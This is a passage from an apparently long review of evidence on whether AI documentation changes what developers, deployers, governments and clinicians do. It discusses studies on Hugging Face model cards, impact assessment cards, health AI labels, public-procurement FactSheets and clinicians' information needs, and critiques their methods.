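The review also found that designers rarely discuss how much work their documentation requires. Creating a template for one of IBM's FactSheets can take six to 24 hours. Some questions require records that an engineer may not be able to see, such as what the company paid the people who labelled the data. Others require engineers to judge whether material might harm a culture they don't know. Programs that draft the answers can save some of this time, but somebody still has to check the draft.

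Many designers left users to fit their documentation tools into a company's databases, deadlines and approval procedures. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want researchers to pause designing new tools and study these obstacles instead. The interviews support that advice, since a better-worded question won't do much to help an engineer who has no time in the schedule and no authority over the data.

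### Looking for a changed system

A brief search of research papers found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which documentation led a developer to change a model, a dataset or a decision about release. The closest evidence is a field study described in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, in which a team had kept poor records of how it chose its model's inputs and performance measures. People then found the test results ambiguous and had trouble explaining the model's outputs. Better records might have prevented this, but the study did not test that.

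Some individual cases suggest that documentation can change what developers do. Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 with a visible one two days after publishing a system card that disclosed it. If the card led to that change, it was probably because readers objected, not because writing it made the company reconsider. Anthropic's staff also found an overlooked security incident while preparing transcripts for METR. This is a clearer example of developers noticing something while preparing material for outsiders, but the transcripts were raw records for a reviewer, not answers on a standard form. Public scoring has also prompted companies to disclose more, but this doesn't show that they changed their models.

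Companies may have useful evidence that they don't publish. A team that found a fault while writing a datasheet and fixed it before release would have little reason to announce it. Some internal records seem to affect later work. A manager at the Kenyan branch of a data-processing company told Miceli and colleagues that staff keep a "lessons learned" folder of clients' complaints and the flaws behind them, and consult it on later projects, sometimes years afterwards. That is one manager's account, but the folder has an advantage over most model cards because the people who write it expect to use it.

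A large developer could test the effect of standard documents fairly easily. It could introduce datasheets to its teams in random order and compare how often teams with and without them added missing data, ran extra tests or delayed a release. The company's records would already contain most of this information. Nearly all of Boyd's engineers could name a problem when asked, so a third set of teams should have a short conversation with an outside colleague instead of filling in a form.

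## Does reading documentation change what deployers do?

A document can help a deployer even if writing it didn't change what the developer did. For example, a hospital that learns from a model card that the training data covered only adults can avoid using the model on its children's wards. But somebody at the hospital has to read the card, understand it, believe it and have the authority to act on it. Most studies of people who read documentation measure their understanding or trust, and very few record what they decide.

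### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues counted the model cards on Hugging Face and also tested whether a better card attracts users. In November 2022, they took 42 fairly popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a new card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and each took about 40 minutes to write. For comparison, the researchers picked 92 similar models at random and left their pages unchanged.

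Downloads can rise because the whole site is growing, or fall because of a holiday. To remove such changes, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards went up, did the same for the comparison models, and subtracted one change from the other:

effect = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

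They estimated this with the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁·Treated + β₂·Post + β₃·(Treated × Post)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the experiment, which stops the most popular models from dominating the result. "Treated" is 1 for models with new cards and 0 for the others, and "Post" is 1 after the cards went up and 0 before. β₂ is the change in the comparison models, and β₃ is the extra change in the models with new cards. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion if nobody had added cards.

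The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, but the comparison models rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect was slightly below zero. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12% on average, nearly all of it from the later batch.

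Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is unconvincing because the three weeks after the later upload also included Thanksgiving, and a general fall in traffic would have affected the comparison models too. The new cards may have helped some models, but measuring how much would take a larger experiment.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people were choosing suitable models. It could mean that more suitable users found the model, or only that a longer page looked more professional. A useful card can also reduce downloads. If it makes clear that a model handles only English, people with French text should stop downloading it. To tell whether cards improve people's choices, researchers would need to know who downloaded the model and what they did with it.

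The preprint's abstract mentions the experiment, but the abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), does not. It is therefore unclear whether the article kept the result.

### What users ask

People who can't find what they need on a model's page can post a question there. Before their work on generated cards, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer studied these posts in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*. They collected discussions from Hugging Face between May 2022 and January 2024, and used a language model to pick out the 11,278 that contained a question. The language model's labels matched the researchers' own on 94% of a sample.

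About 31% of the questions got no reply. The paper's abstract states that 40.1% remained open without a response, but that is a share of the discussions still open, equal to 28.8% of all the questions. About 62% of the answered questions had a first reply within a day, and the median reply was 24 words long. This suggests that many of the answers would have fitted easily into a card.

The researchers then checked the questions by hand and estimated that a standard model card would have answered 42.5% of them. This assumes the developer fills in the card properly and people read it before asking. On the other hand, the posted questions leave out people who couldn't find an answer and switched to another model without asking.

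Many of the remaining questions were about how to run the model or what hardware it needs, and Toma and colleagues recommend adding sections on both. Overall, the discussions were mostly about technical details and troubleshooting. Many of the people posting had probably already chosen the model and were trying to get it working. A developer who wrote a card only to answer their questions might therefore improve the installation instructions and leave out the disaggregated results, which show whether the model works equally well for groups such as older men.

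### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments on whether readers understand a document. An impact assessment is a report on the benefits and risks of a particular use of AI. The researchers designed a short version with help from 12 people in focus groups. It lists each risk beside the steps taken to reduce it, and has grids that show what data the system collects and whom each risk affects.

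They then recruited 235 people online: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the American population. Each person read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They had the card for one system and a full report for the other. The report covered the same content in more words. After reading each document, they wrote an email recommending or opposing the system.

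Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Readers | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group did better with the card, by at least one mark out of five, and people finished sooner. Even the compliance experts, who might have wanted the detail, wrote better emails with it. Members of the public preferred the card by 70% to 30%.

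However, "quality" means how well people used the document to support their recommendation. An email earned marks for making a clear recommendation, being specific to the system, and covering risks, data, benefits and ways to reduce the risks. The card covers these four topics in separate sections, which makes them easy to find and mention. The researchers treated neither recommendation as correct, so an email could get full marks for supporting a system that the supermarket ought to reject. None of their five measures recorded whether the card led to different recommendations than the report did.

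Some participants noticed what the card left out. One developer said it was so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues agree that cards can't replace detailed reports when someone has to prove compliance. A harder test would put a serious fault in the full report, such as a lack of testing on dark-skinned customers for a face recogniser, and check whether readers of the card were less likely to reject the system than readers of the report.

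Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Bracamonte and colleagues tested shorter and longer model cards on people without expertise in AI. Readers found the longer cards harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Lower trust isn't necessarily a drawback, because a little more suspicion is useful if the model is poor.

### When labels raise trust

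Several health studies have measured trust, which is easier to measure than good judgement. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Each patient chose between two labels 16 times, and the researchers varied eight pieces of information to see which affected the choice.

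Four kinds of information had a clear effect: regulatory approval, a high accuracy figure, checking by a health professional, and an explanation of what the AI adds to ordinary care. Each raised patients' likelihood of trusting the device by 14.1% to 19.3% and of accepting it by 13.3% to 17.9%. Information on data privacy and on how the company manages safety problems mattered less.

Patients have good reason to prefer an accurate, approved device. But the labels described a device that doesn't exist, so the experiment couldn't show whether patients trusted good devices more than bad ones. Patients also chose on a screen, with no doctor to ask and no consequences for their health.

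Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, interviewed 18 heart patients about a more detailed label. These patients also valued regulatory status and a recommendation from their own clinicians. Looking for these is sensible, since few patients can assess an accuracy study themselves, but it means relying on a regulator or hospital to have read the technical evidence properly.

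### What vendors tell governments

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet is closer to a real decision because governments ask vendors for it when considering a purchase. It adapts the idea of IBM's FactSheet to public procurement and has 23 open-ended questions. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

Kuehnert and colleagues examined the 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. They scored the answers for completeness, not accuracy, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3, using a scheme from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit.

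Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing their training data. One of these wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Another ten got the middle score, usually because they named the type of data but not its source.

Reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one vendors gave no results, although 18 of them mentioned some kind of metric. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an outsider could not have repeated any of the tests. A city would usually have been unable to compare two products on accuracy.

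Many answers read like advertising. One vendor wrote that its product could "revolutionize government operations". Another, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed to write reports. A buyer would also want to know how often the reports were wrong.

### Why the answers are so thin

Kuehnert and colleagues mostly blame the incompatible purposes people expect the form to serve, rather than its questions or dishonest vendors. Governments want it to help them assess risk and quality. Vendors want it to attract customers, and the Coalition encourages this by publishing completed FactSheets in a searchable register. Vendors also have to complete a FactSheet to join the Coalition, so some treat it as a formality.

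Some officials had little interest in technical detail. One said they didn't care about the programming and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. Others did want details, particularly about training data, but worried that their colleagues would not be able to interpret them.

Vendors also feared that competitors would read their answers. One did not want to disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies felt the risk more, since they often have no legal staff to advise them on what is safe to publish. A private form would only partly solve the problem, because public records laws can force governments to release what vendors send them.

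Other vendors could not describe the training data because the supplier of the model in their product hadn't shared that information. Some interviewees suggested adding standard answers for the most widely used models. That would save vendors work and show which model the product used, but would not reveal anything the supplier keeps secret.

### Starting a conversation

A poor answer can still be useful if the buyer follows it up. One vendor, asked about conditions in which its product works badly, replied that this would "totally depend on the use case". A city could then describe its own use and ask again. Another vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through compulsory human review, so the city could ask who does the reviewing and what they check.

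Several interviewees valued the FactSheet for this reason. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that governments should treat the form as the start of a longer exchange. They advise the Coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone. They also want governments to share their experience of products with one another, and to combine documents with independent audits, trial runs and tests of their own.

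The evidence that vendors leave out basic facts is strong, because anyone with the same forms could score them again. The evidence that the forms start useful conversations is weaker, because it comes from interviews with people mostly already involved with the Coalition. The researchers did not follow individual purchases, so they can't say how often a city asked a follow-up question, got a better answer and then changed the contract or refused to buy. They had also volunteered with the Coalition and shared early findings with its members, which helped them understand how people use the form but may have made them more inclined to find a constructive role for it.

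The advice to run tests is easier to support. Seattle learned from its own test how CivCheck performed on local plans. Results from another city could not have shown this, even if the vendor had reported them frankly.

Testing takes staff time, though, and a small town may not have 29 old applications ready or anyone to compare the results. Such a town could find another city's test report more useful than a FactSheet, as long as the report identified the rules the software had checked.

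### What clinicians want to know

Doctors have a more specific use for documentation, because they have to decide whether a model suits a particular patient. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI.

The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it covered and which patients the developer had excluded. One said a doctor could easily overlook exclusions such as pregnancy and obesity in daily practice. As an example of misuse, the researchers cite a Dutch tool that estimated the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who had completed treatment. Others used it to decide on the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

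The clinicians also wanted performance figures relevant to a decision. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure used for Epic's sepsis model. A doctor can't tell from an AUC how many alerts to expect or how many patients the model will miss, because both depend on the alert threshold.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients have sepsis. At one threshold, a model might catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 10% of the others. It would then produce 40 correct alerts and 95 false alarms, and miss 10 patients. At a stricter threshold, the same model might catch 60% and wrongly flag 4%. It would then produce 30 correct alerts and 38 false alarms, but miss 20 patients. The AUC is the same in both cases. Staff in an intensive care unit might prefer the first threshold, while staff on a busy general ward might not be able to respond to so many alerts.

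Mingels and colleagues showed the participants three documents about the same model: a model card; TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers; and Model Facts, a summary for clinicians based on the information boxes for medicines. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But they felt that Model Facts lacked some details that TRIPOD-AI included, such as who was left out of the training data.

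This doesn't show that model cards are the wrong format for hospitals. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, and participants may have been reacting to the layout, which the researchers deliberately varied by using bullet points in one document, a table in another and prose in the third. The clinicians who took part were also probably more interested in AI than most, since 18 of the 26 the researchers invited did not take part.

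Even these clinicians doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read much. They wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail for anyone who asked for it. Some also suggested training sessions. The full document may be more useful to the hospital committees that choose tools.

### Do hospitals turn tools down?

It is hard to find published evidence that hospitals test or reject AI tools because of the tools' documentation. Mingels and colleagues asked clinicians what they would like to read, but not what their hospitals had bought. Healthcare Dive reported that US officials also cited a lack of definitive evidence when they proposed dropping the federal model-card rule for health software.

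A hospital could reject a tool because of its model card without announcing the decision, so purchasing committees' records would be a good place to look for such effects. They might show whether members asked for a missing test result, ran a trial on the hospital's own patients or restricted the tool to certain wards.

Some of the AI specialists whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted software to enforce the limits stated in a model's documentation. If a model had been trained only on adults, the software could block predictions for children or show a warning first. This would work even if nobody had read the documentation. Clinicians disagreed about the idea. Some feared that doctors would start to ignore frequent warnings, and one objected to fixed age limits because some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. A hospital could let doctors override the block and record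 their reasons, which would also give it a list of the patients for whom the stated limits had mattered.
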